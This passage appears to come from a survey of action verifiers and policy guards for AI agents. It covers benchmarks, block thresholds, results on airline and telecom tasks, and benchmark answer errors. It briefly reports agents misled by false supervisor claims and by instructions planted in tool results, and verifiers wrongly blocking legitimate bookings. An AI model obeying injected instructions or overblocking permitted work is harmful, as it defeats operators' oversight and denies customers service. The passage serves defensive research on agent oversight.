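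Web-Shepherd also helped agents choose actions. On 165 web tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o mini proposed five actions at each step and carried out the one Web-Shepherd scored highest. This raised its success rate from 23.6% to 34.5%, or 18 more tasks. With the same verifier, an agent based on GPT-4o improved from 31.5% to 39.4%. Its success rate fell to 26.7% when GPT-4o mini judged its actions instead, so using a weak verifier can be worse than using none.

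Kim and colleagues estimate that judging with Web-Shepherd costs about a tenth as much as with GPT-4o mini and a hundredth as much as with GPT-4o. These ratios are based on 2025 prices for models that are now old, so they could be quite different today.

Web-Shepherd made three kinds of mistake most often. It incorrectly predicted what an action would lead to, such as when it gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information. It misinterpreted the effects of earlier actions, which led the agent to repeat them. It also put impossible goals on the checklist, such as using a filter that the website didn't have.

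### A classifier with an adjustable threshold

A verifier that ranks actions only needs to score better ones higher, but one that blocks actions needs a cut-off score. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to set one. The system it describes converts a repeated desktop job, such as filing expense reports, into a program that calls a model only to interpret the screen. Because the screen may differ from the one the program was built for, a verifier checks every action that changes something.

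The verifier receives the task, the line of code, a comment explaining the step, the current screen and a list of actions already taken. It must answer "yes" if the action should run now and "no" otherwise. The system doesn't simply take the likelier answer but calculates

p_no = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where each probability includes variants such as "No" and "NO". It blocks the action if p_no is at least θ, the threshold. With θ = 0.78, probabilities of 0.60 for "no" and 0.15 for "yes" give p_no = 0.80, and the system blocks the action. If "yes" had a probability of 0.20, p_no would be 0.75 and the action would go ahead, even though "no" was still the likelier answer.

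To choose θ, a company first runs the verifier without letting it block anything. It then finds the share of successful runs in which at least one action would have been blocked, and picks the lowest θ that keeps this share within an agreed limit. A lower θ also flags more failed runs, so this choice detects as many failures as the limit allows. The method treats every action in a successful run as correct, which isn't always true. It also counts a failed run as detected if the verifier flags any action in it, even a harmless one.

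Suh and colleagues tested two models with θ = 0.78. They measured wrong blocks on programs known to work. To measure wrong passes, they started such programs from unexpected screens, which produced 24 actions that the verifier should have blocked.

| Verifier | Correct runs wrongly blocked | Bad actions wrongly passed | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | At most 8.4% in any setting | 17 of 24 (71%) | 1.5 seconds |
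| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4% to 25.0%, depending on the setting | 6 of 24 (25%) | 1.6 seconds |

One model rarely interrupted good runs but missed most of the bad actions, while the other caught most of them but interrupted up to a quarter of good runs. There were only 24 bad actions, so the true miss rates could plausibly be 51–85% for the first model and 12–45% for the second. Both models used the same threshold, so part of the difference may simply reflect how readily each one answers "no".

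The two error rates also have different units. A run counts as wrongly blocked if the verifier stops any of its actions. Each program contains about six checked statements, so a rate of 8.4% per run is about 1.4% per action if errors are independent.

These results may be better than a company would get in practice. Almost none of the programs for one group of tasks had the comments that the verifier was meant to read, so the researchers had another model add them. They also gave the verifier two extra reasons to block an action, both for cases that the original instructions had missed on unexpected screens.

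Unlike systems that focus on the riskiest calls, Suh and colleagues also check reversible actions. If a cookie notice covers the page, for example, a harmless click may do nothing, and every later step will act on the wrong page. Checking the screen before the next action can reveal that the previous one had no effect. Suh and colleagues would rather miss some bad actions than interrupt good runs, provided that a separate safeguard covers irreversible actions such as payments.

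### AgentProcessBench

AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues, is the broadest test of prompted verifiers described here. It contains 1,000 runs with 8,509 human-labelled steps. Five agents, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted 200 tasks from four benchmarks: HotpotQA and GAIA, which involve finding information; BFCL, which tests tool calls; and τ²-Bench. The labels follow the good, neutral and bad scheme described earlier, including its error-propagation rule.

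Two experts labelled each run separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance. They then settled their differences by discussion.

The annotators could see official solutions, as well as labels suggested by three language models, which may have made their answers more alike. To test this, Fan and colleagues had a different group relabel 100 runs without the models' suggestions. That group agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. The researchers conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier rather than biasing it, but the suggestions may still account for some of the five-point difference.

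They then tested 20 models as verifiers, most of them released in 2025 or early 2026. Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the model's label matches the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the model and the human mark the same step as the first bad one, or both find no bad step. The table gives a selection.

| Verifier | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy | Step accuracy on τ²-Bench |
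|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% | 83.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% | 71.8% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 42.1% | 56.9% |

The best model's step accuracy was close to the 84.1% that the second group of people achieved. However, based on the published shares of good steps, a verifier that called every step good would score roughly 63%, and eight of the 20 models scored lower. On BFCL, the same verifier would score about 77%, better than most of the models.

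Even so, the models' most common mistake was to label bad steps as good, so they would miss many bad actions if used as action verifiers. They missed small factual errors in long texts, subtle mistakes in tool calls, and repeated attempts at something that had already failed. Sometimes they marked a good step as bad because of a restriction that didn't exist. Which error is more common can depend on the prompt and the definition of a bad action. For example, GPT-4.1 flagged about two-thirds of correct actions in Saeidi and colleagues' retail test.

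Neutral steps were the hardest for the models to classify. Mistaking them for good steps matters less when a verifier is used to block actions, since neutral steps should be allowed anyway. But when a system picks the run with the most good steps, this mistake favors runs with unnecessary steps.

Finding the first error was harder than labelling steps. After an obvious mistake, many later steps are bad too, so a verifier can label most of them correctly without finding the first error. On the longest quarter of runs, first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, while step accuracy fell by 4 to 13.

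A verifier also can't find an error it can't observe. Suh and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 models to find the step where their programs first went wrong, based on screenshots and code. In ten failures that became visible on screen, the models identified the right step seven times and a neighbouring one twice. In six failures entirely inside a script, the models were wrong every time because they didn't have access to the script's output.

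Training on human labels can help. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the runs, and its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. But each task has five runs, so unless the split kept all five runs of a task together, the model may have been tested on tasks it was trained on.

The share of good steps is also a poor measure of an agent. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents but had a relatively high share of good steps, because it often gave up before it could make more mistakes.

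### Choosing the best of eight attempts

Fan and colleagues also tested whether step labels help pick a successful attempt. Each judge chose among eight attempts at research questions from GAIA, using one of four methods. It could take the first attempt it labeled successful, the one with the most good steps, or the one with the highest share of good steps. The fourth, combined method selected by predicted outcome and then by step labels, as in the error-propagation test. The table shows how often the chosen attempt was correct.

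| Judge | Predicted outcome | Combined | Highest share of good steps | Most good steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 43.4% | 47.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 45.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 50.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% | 54.7% | 49.1% |

The step labels worked better than the predicted outcome for the two Qwen judges and worse for the other three. Combining the labels with the predicted outcome beat the predicted outcome alone for every judge, although the first Qwen judge did better still with the share of good steps. The number of good steps was never the best method, perhaps because it favours long runs.

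The combined method beat the predicted outcome by one to eight questions on a test of about 53. Taking the most common answer among the eight attempts, without any verifier, gave 49.1%, and only three judges did better than that with the combined method. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%. The method also requires eight complete attempts, which is reasonable for answering a research question but not for issuing a refund.

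### ToolPRMBench

An agent often has to choose between actions before completing any run. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice with 984 cases, each containing the history of a run, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. A verifier that guessed would score 50%.

The researchers produced the wrong actions in two ways. In offline sampling, a model proposes an action at one step of a correct run, which is used as the wrong action if it differs meaningfully from the recorded one. This isolates single mistakes but can mislabel a valid alternative as wrong. In online sampling, an agent attempts the whole task, and if it fails, a language model finds the first mistake and suggests a correction. This produces more realistic failures but relies on the language model to identify the right step.

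GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked the labels. The researchers kept cases that all three accepted, dropped those that all three rejected, and had people review some of the rest. In a sample of 100 cases that the models had checked, people agreed with 96.

Li and colleagues also trained three verifiers based on Qwen3-4B. ToolPRM-Base learned to pick an action, ToolPRM-CoT learned to write out its reasoning first, and ToolPRM-GRPO learned by trial and error, with a reward for each correct choice. The training cases came from BFCL and ToolSandbox, two of the four benchmarks in the test.

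| Verifier | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 86.7% | 40.8% | 75.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.1% | 35.2% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 52.0% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1% | 65.1% | 47.7% | 77.7% | 57.1% |
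| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1% | 56.9% | 57.7% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

ToolPRM-GRPO has the highest average only because of its score on BFCL, a benchmark it had trained on. On the other three benchmarks, it averages 76%, while the three commercial models average 84% to 85%. It still generalised better than the other two trained verifiers, which scored lower on GTA and ToolTalk than the untrained Qwen3-4B. Web-Shepherd did no better than guessing overall, so skill at judging web pages didn't transfer to tool calls.

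The commercial models score below 50% on BFCL, which is puzzling. One explanation is that the benchmark's tools have unusual rules. In one case, an agent has to copy files into another folder. The wrong action gives the copy command full file paths, which would work on an ordinary computer, but the benchmark's copy command accepts only names in the current folder. The correct action is to change folders first. A model that relies on general knowledge will tend to choose the wrong action.

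Faulty labels could also contribute. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 helped check the cases, yet their own choices differed from more than half of the BFCL labels. They may have accepted proposed labels too readily when asked only to confirm them.

Verifiers that scored higher on the benchmark helped the agent more when the researchers used them to guide a choice among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL. Those that scored below 50% often reduced the agent's success.

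### Judging before and after seeing the output

Scoring an action would be easier for all these verifiers if they had its result. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) use results in training. They ran alternative actions by coding agents from the same starting point and recorded the output. GPT-5.6 then scored each action using its output. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 30,000 of these labels to predict an action's result and score the action without access to the output.

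One example suggests that seeing the output isn't always enough. The agent had to fix a function that mistook the addresses of Mercurial projects for those of Git projects (Mercurial and Git are systems for tracking changes to code). The existing tests also required the function to accept GitHub addresses that don't end in ".git" and to report an error for unknown addresses.

A judge given only the proposed actions chose an edit that fixed the Mercurial addresses but treated every unknown address as Git. A second judge, also given the output, chose an edit that reported unknown addresses but rejected valid GitHub ones. A third judge was given the output and wrote a checklist before scoring. It chose to rerun the two failing addresses without changing any code, the action the researchers preferred.

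The output may not have helped the second judge because replacing a file in this way normally prints nothing. The damage would have appeared only when the tests ran.

This example is weak evidence for checklists. It covers a single decision, and the preferred action is debatable. The agent had already run both addresses and confirmed the fault, so the other two judges called another run redundant. The third judge suggested in its summary that the function might already work, which contradicted the agent's test, so it reached the preferred answer partly through a mistake.

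Zou and colleagues also tested the trained verifier on 500 software-repair tasks. The verifier scores the agent's proposed action, and if the score falls below a threshold, the agent generates alternatives and carries out the highest-scoring one. Costs in the table are relative to the same agent without a verifier and exclude the cost of running the small model.

| Verifier | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: tasks solved | Cost |
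|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Agent's own model, every step | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Untrained small model, every step | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Untrained small model, selected steps | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
| Trained small model, selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

The trained verifier compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps, while the untrained one did so at 8% to 13%. Its gain of 1.7 percentage points with each agent is modest, since results for the same setting typically varied by about one point between repeated trials. Training added only 0.3 points for one agent and 0.7 for the other, so the clearest result is that checking a few selected steps takes much less computation than checking all of them.

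More checking could even do harm. On a subset of 202 tasks, a simpler version of the trained verifier raised the success rate from 68.5% to 72.3% when it intervened at only 0.5% of steps, but lowered it to 67.2% when it chose the action at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest this may be because the verifier was trained on clearly different actions, many of them from models of unequal ability, whereas the alternatives a single agent proposes may differ only slightly.

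## Rules and language-model judges on the same airline tasks

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard, their learned verifier, with ToolGuard, a rule-based verifier by Zwerdling and colleagues. They used each to check the actions of the same three agents on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-Bench, with the same model playing the customer.

### ToolGuard

ToolGuard turns a written policy into guard code for each tool. First, a language model matches each policy statement to the tools it governs, quotes the supporting text, and writes example requests that comply with the statement or violate it. For cancel_reservation, one compliant example is a request to cancel an economy booking made 18 hours ago, and one violation is a request to cancel an uninsured economy booking made 36 hours ago.

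The system then turns these examples into tests. A model writes the guard code and revises it until the code passes every test or the attempts run out. A person can review the assignments and the code.

Both stages introduce errors. GPT-4o, the best model overall at the first stage, found 77% of the policy passages that people had linked to the tools, and did worse when the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document. GPT-4.1 was the best at writing the code, and its guards passed on average 82% of 61 hand-written tests when people had assigned the policy statements and 75% when GPT-4o had assigned them. The guards failed more often on acceptable calls than on violations. Zwerdling and colleagues attribute this to invented code that stopped the guards from finishing.

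On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, ToolGuard raised the agent's average success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks in which it succeeded in all ten attempts from 22.7% to 50.0%. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised that share only to 27.3%. The test left out ordinary requests, so it did not measure how often ToolGuard would block a legitimate booking. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that adds ToolGuard to agent workflows.

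### PolicyGuard

PolicyGuard queries a language model once before each write action. The prompt contains the proposed tool call, the full airline policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation so far, including the results of earlier lookups. The model marks each checklist item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it also writes one to three sentences telling the agent what is missing, such as an offer of travel insurance.

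GPT 5.4 wrote the checklists from the policy. Kang and colleagues compared them with the policy by hand and found that the checklists fully covered 34 of its 43 requirements, partly covered 8 and missed one, the ban on changing cabin after a flight has departed. Five of the 48 checklist items were requirements that are not in the policy. Under the verifier's instructions, the policy is therefore authoritative and the checklist is a guide.

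PolicyGuard raised pass^4 by 6 to 12 percentage points when it had both the policy and the checklist, but by only 2 points for each agent when it had the policy alone.

### What a guard needs to know

Kang and colleagues divided the airline policy into 43 requirements and identified what a guard would need to check each one. A guard can check 14 of them, such as the limit of five passengers, from the call's arguments alone. Checking the other 29 (67%) requires information from the dialogue or earlier lookups.

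According to their labels, 10 of the 29 requirements need only a lookup, such as a reservation's cabin class, which a rule-based gate can do itself. The other 19 depend at least partly on the dialogue, including whether the agent offered insurance and why the customer wants to cancel. PolicyGuard doesn't check a few of those 19 either, because it checks only write actions and they govern messages or transfers to a human agent.

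The paper proves that a guard cannot check consent from the call alone. Suppose Mia Li's agent calls book_reservation for a new flight to San Francisco. In one run, the agent has listed the details and she has said yes. In another, it has never asked her. Only the first call is acceptable, but the two calls are identical, so a guard that receives only the call must give the same verdict both times. One of those verdicts is wrong, and a better model or more computation would not fix it.

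The proof also shows how much accuracy the guard loses. Let p be the chance that a call complies with the policy, given the call and everything before it. Let g be the guard's score, from 0 for certainly bad to 1 for certainly acceptable. For a given history, the expected squared error is

p(1 − g)² + (1 − p)g² = p(1 − p) + (p − g)²

A guard that receives the whole history can remove the second term by setting g equal to p, but the term p(1 − p) remains. A guard that receives only the call must use the same value of g for every history that could have led to that call. The best value is the average of p over those histories, and the extra error is then the variance of p across them.

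Suppose customers had agreed to 80% of otherwise identical bookings. Then p is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, the best score is 0.8, and the extra error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the guard has to answer yes or no, it makes the fewest errors by allowing every booking, including the 20% without consent.

This result comes from the guard's input, not from whether the guard is code or a model. Kang and colleagues showed this by removing the dialogue from the input to a version of PolicyGuard that had the policy but no checklist. GPT 5.4, as the verifier, then approved no write actions in the 104 runs on tasks that required one, so all of those runs failed. With the dialogue restored, 26% succeeded. On tasks where the agent should refuse, the verifier without dialogue did slightly better than the one with it (99% against 96%), as a verifier that blocks everything would.

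### Results with three agents

In 24 of the 50 tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request, and in the other 26 it has to make a change. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed in all four attempts.

| Agent | Verifier | Refusal tasks (of 24) | Write tasks (of 26) | pass^4 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | 46% | – |
| | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 | 52% | +6 |
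| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | 72% | – |
| | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% | −14 |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 | 78% | +6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | 48% | – |
| | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 | 44% | −4 |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 | 60% | +12 |

Both verifiers improved refusals, but ToolGuard made two of the agents much less reliable at legitimate changes. With GPT 5.4, ToolGuard raised pass^4 even though the agent's average success rate fell from 64.0% to 57.5%, because the agent's successes were concentrated in the same tasks.

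PolicyGuard's benefit also came mainly from refusals. Across the three agents, the guarded agent succeeded in all four attempts on 20 tasks where the unguarded agent had failed at least once, and the reverse happened on 5 tasks. On write tasks alone, the counts were 7 and 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the test treats the three agents' results on the same task as independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

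Part of the gain may come simply from making the agent reconsider its actions. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own write actions with the same policy and checklist, its pass^4 rose by 4 points, compared with 12 points when a separate verifier reviewed them. Kang and colleagues ran this comparison with only one agent.

ToolGuard might have done better in this comparison if its guards had received the chat history. Zwerdling and colleagues list that history among a guard's inputs, partly so that the guard can check consent, but Kang and colleagues report that the guards they ran did not receive it. The model they compared with this guard code did receive the history.

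PolicyGuard also helped little outside the airline domain. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, it raised pass^4 from 59.6% to 60.5% in retail and from 19.3% to 20.2% in telecom, or one more task out of 114 in each domain. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, notes that agents also fail by omitting required steps before or outside the guarded write actions. Its new verifier represents the policy as a set of workflows and guides the agent through each step. The paper reports an average pass^4 gain of 20 points.

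### Block rates and recall

ToolGuard blocked a larger share of write actions with every agent, but caught a smaller share of the ones Kang and colleagues counted as bad.

| Agent | ToolGuard: calls blocked | ToolGuard: recall | PolicyGuard: calls blocked | PolicyGuard: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.9% | 12 of 15 (80%) | 44.1% | 14 of 14 (100%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 2 of 3 (67%) | 37.1% | 3 of 4 (75%) |
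| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.1% | 5 of 16 (31%) | 57.8% | 18 of 19 (95%) |

These recall figures are rough. Instead of labeling each call, the researchers counted every write action in a refusal task as bad and every write action in a write task as acceptable. Booking the wrong flight in a task that required a booking would therefore count as acceptable. Very few calls were counted as bad, especially for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually refused forbidden requests without a verifier's help.

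The same labels would give PolicyGuard a precision of only 13% with GPT 5.4, because 95 of its 109 blocks occurred in write tasks. But many of those 95 blocks may have been correct, for instance because the agent had not yet asked for confirmation. Accurate precision and recall figures would both require labels for each call.

Kang and colleagues examined some individual cases, including the two supposedly bad calls that PolicyGuard missed. Both were real errors. In one, the verifier accepted the agent's claim that a gift card held enough money for a $192 fare difference. In the other, it accepted that a flight existed on the requested date because the agent said so. The airline's software rejected both calls, so they did no harm. A few lines of code with access to the records would have caught either mistake.

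PolicyGuard also raised false alarms because it applied its checklist too literally. One customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the Gemini verifier blocked the call because the reply was not simply "yes". The unguarded agent completed this task in all four attempts, but the guarded agent succeeded only once. In another task, the verifier required a formal insurance offer after the customer had already declined insurance, and the guarded agent succeeded in two attempts instead of four.

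A verifier that relies on the conversation may also be misled by false statements in it. In one test of the 24 refusal tasks, the simulated customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request. GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard completed 21 tasks in all four attempts, down from 24 without the claim, while the unguarded agent completed 18 in both cases. PolicyGuard is instructed to rely on tool results over customers' claims, which should help against false claims like this one. That instruction offers less protection when the tool result itself contains false instructions. When the researchers planted false instructions in tool results, the guarded agent completed 22 tasks and the unguarded agent 16.

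These results all come from one simulated airline, and the outcome of a single task changes pass^4 by two points. GPT-4.1 played every customer, and real customers may express consent less clearly.

### What each kind of check costs

A rule-based guard needs no model calls while the agent works, but this doesn't always make it cheaper to use. Kang and colleagues measured what 200 airline runs cost with each agent:

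| Agent | No verifier | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | $10.83 | $11.67 | $13.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $47.07 | $58.76 | $50.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $18.48 | $21.45 | $19.86 |

ToolGuard cost more than PolicyGuard with two of the three agents, probably because its blocks made conversations longer. ToolGuard added about four to six messages to each run on a write task, compared with two to four for PolicyGuard. Its fixed error messages often led agents to retry without knowing what to fix, while PolicyGuard named the missing step.

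PolicyGuard's larger drawback is delay. The average run took 40% longer with GPT 5.4, 49% longer with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66% longer with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The typical wait for an approved write action was between 8 and 19 seconds, which a customer would notice.

A smaller verifier removes most of this delay. When GPT 5.4-mini checked GPT 5.4's actions, the typical wait fell from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds, and the average run took about as long as one without a verifier. The total cost fell by about 13%. Pass^4 was 52%, 6 points higher than with no verifier but 6 points lower than with the full-size one. Most of the drop from the full-size verifier came from refusal tasks. A company could therefore use a cheaper model to judge actions than to carry them out, but more violations would be missed.

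Yu and colleagues, who built the rule compiler NOMOS, argue that rules can achieve similar results without the delay. They wrote their own version of PolicyGuard and compared it with their compiled gate on the airline tasks, using a smaller agent. The average run took 37.1 seconds with the model verifier, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with the gate. The model verifier made 347 model calls in 250 runs, while the gate made none and took about three microseconds per decision.

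Task success did not differ significantly between the model verifier and the gate. The average was 47.2% with the verifier and 47.6% with the gate, and the share of tasks completed in all five attempts was 38% and 32%, respectively. However, the test had only 50 tasks, and the confidence interval for the difference in that share runs from 6 points in the gate's favour to 18 points in the verifier's. When the verifier was a locally run model, the share fell to 16%, significantly below the gate's. This matters for companies that can't send customers' conversations to an outside provider.

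### Consent as a recorded fact

The gate can check consent because it keeps a record of the customer's agreement until a write action uses it. The two calls to book Mia Li's flight are identical, but the gate has a recorded agreement for only one of them, so it can allow that one and block the other. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' proof, which applies only to guards whose input omits the relevant history.

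Both kinds of verifier still have difficulty recognising agreement in free text. Kang and colleagues point out that the FORGE monitor's published airline rules search messages for listed keywords, so they can miss a paraphrase. Their own verifier made a similar mistake when it required the literal word "yes".

Verdicts also depend on how much a single "yes" covers. Yu and colleagues replayed their airline and retail rules over successful runs of an unguarded agent and had a language model review 109 of the resulting refusals. The model judged 57 of the refused calls acceptable. In 48 of those 57 cases, the disagreement arose because the gate used the stricter of the two readings of the consent rule described earlier and the model used the looser one. The company would have to choose a reading whichever kind of verifier it used.

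### Small questions combined by code

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents a hybrid called JevAct, which uses code for facts in the records and a model for facts in the conversation. Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the policy into three things for each write tool:

- yes/no questions, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed the cancellation
- a logical rule that combines the answers
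- a function that calculates facts such as hours since booking and reports any violation the records prove

While the agent works, a model called Kev answers the questions. It returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and it can answer all the questions about a call in one pass. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or lower, so an uncertain answer doesn't stop the call.

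If Mia Li's agent tries to cancel her booking at 18:30, the function calculates that 24.5 hours have passed and checks for another reason to allow the cancellation. Kev judges whether she asked for the cancellation and confirmed it. If the function finds a violation or the logical rule fails, the agent has to reconsider.

JevAct sends an action back at most twice and then lets the next proposal through unchecked, so an agent that keeps proposing the forbidden cancellation could still make it.

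The airline results were mixed. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed in all three attempts.

| Agent | Without JevAct | With JevAct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 66% |

Most of these differences amount to only one or two tasks. JevAct also sent back few proposals from the stronger agents, averaging 0.08 per run for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.03 for Qwen3.8-27B.

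Code seems to have contributed more than the questions. In a test with GPT-4.1 and one attempt per task, success was 50% without checks, 57% with Kev's questions alone, 68% with code alone and 72% with both. Sending back every write action once, whether or not anything was wrong, left success at 50%, so the benefit for GPT-4.1 depended on flagging the right calls. But when the researchers repeated this comparison with gpt-oss-120b as the agent and a different model as the customer, sending back every write action worked as well as JevAct, so that agent may have needed only a second chance.

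The choice of model to answer the questions affected cost more than success. GPT-4.1 succeeded in about 67% to 72% of runs whether Kev or one of four general-purpose language models answered them. The researchers estimate that Kev cost $0.0017 per task, compared with $0.0156 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $0.0231 for GPT-4.1. The estimate for Kev assumes a fully occupied processor, so a company with less traffic would pay more per task.

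JevAct did better on telecom tasks, where agents often give up too soon. There it also checks the agent's decision to transfer the customer or stop trying, and sends back any unfinished troubleshooting steps. All eight agents improved, and the share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 points. However, when gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1, the change was −1.8 points (95% interval −7.9 to +4.4), so the large improvement may depend on how GPT-4.1 behaves as a customer.

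In a separate test on 260 labelled airline write actions, Kev's cautious threshold led it to flag only 2 of the 159 acceptable actions, but also only 32 of the 101 bad ones. Better answers to the compiled questions would not have caught 42 of the bad actions, because these violated none of the questions, which cover the airline's policy but not what the customer asked for.

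## Outcome checks and their errors

An agent can obey every rule in an airline's policy and still book the wrong flight. An outcome check can catch this error by comparing the result with what the customer wanted. The check can itself be wrong if it relies on an incorrect account of what the customer wanted or on poor evidence of what the agent did.

### Four ways to judge an outcome

A program can compare the final database with an expected one, as τ-bench does, or test particular facts about the result. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks, inspects the final state of the computer and its applications with task-specific scripts. WorkArena, which tests office work in the ServiceNow platform, checks the relevant records and fields. WebArena checks the agent's answer, the final web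 address or the contents of a page.

A language model can also judge whether the agent succeeded by reading a record of the run or looking at its screenshots. Or a verifier can inspect the system after the agent has finished, for example by opening files, querying a database or looking through an application's menus.

| Check | Needs a known answer? | Use on a live request |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an expected database | Yes, a complete end state | Seldom possible |
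| Tests or assertions | Yes, the facts that must hold | Possible if many requests share the same condition |
| Model reads the run | No | Possible |
| Verifier inspects the system | No | Possible if the verifier has access |

Only a benchmark comes with a complete expected database, but a live service can sometimes reuse assertions. For example, a telecom company can test whether a customer's phone has service again without knowing which fault caused the problem.

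### Matching write actions to a reference

Researchers at Meta combine action checking with a known answer in *ARE* (2025), a platform for building simulated environments. Its benchmark, Gaia2, simulates a smartphone with apps for email, messages, contacts and so on. For each task, annotators record the shortest sequence of write actions that solves it, and which of those actions depend on others. When the agent reports back to the user, the verifier does the following:

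1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool and fails the run if the counts differ from the reference.
2. It takes each reference action in turn and looks for an unmatched agent action that used the same tool.
3. It compares the arguments. Some must be identical, such as the ID of the email the agent is answering. A language model compares the others, such as the text of the reply.
4. It checks that the agent had already completed every action on which this one depends.
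5. If the task sets a time for the action, it checks that the agent acted within a permitted window.

The verifier ignores read actions, because an agent can gather the same information in many ways.

This method catches some errors that a comparison of final states would miss. If an agent adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it, the final calendar is right, but the run fails because of the extra write action. The order of actions matters too. If the reference requires Mia Li's agent to book her new seat before cancelling the old one, the run fails if the agent cancels first, even if the final database is the same.

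The verifier can also reject good work, because it assumes that only the reference write actions are acceptable. An agent that contacts someone through the Messages app fails if the reference uses Chats. By the same logic, two short emails would fail if the reference has one long one. The designers try to avoid this by wording each task so that only one set of write actions solves it, but real requests can rarely be solved in only one way.

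On 450 runs that people had labelled, the verifier, which used Llama 3.3 70B, had 99% precision and 95% recall. The same model had 53% precision and 83% recall when it received all the criteria in one prompt, so splitting the judgment into small comparisons helped a great deal. However, the labels recorded the verdict that the verifier was expected to give, so the figures may not count it as an error when the verifier rejects a valid alternative.

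### Faulty reference answers

A check that compares an outcome with a reference can be wrong if the reference is wrong. Princeton HAL lists faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. Its cleaned version of the benchmark keeps only the other 26 tasks. Cuadron and colleagues instead repaired the tasks to make τ-bench Verified, and their appendix lists corrections to 24 airline answers.

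In one of these tasks, Ethan Martin complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel his reservation. The policy allows the agent to offer a certificate for a delay only if the customer changes or cancels. The original answer nevertheless sends him a $150 certificate, so the expected database contains one. The corrected answer only looks up his details and leaves the database unchanged. If the task requires no particular fact in the agent's messages, the scores are as follows:

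| What the agent does | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the reservation and declines to compensate him | 0 | 1 |
| Sends a $150 certificate | 1 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 |

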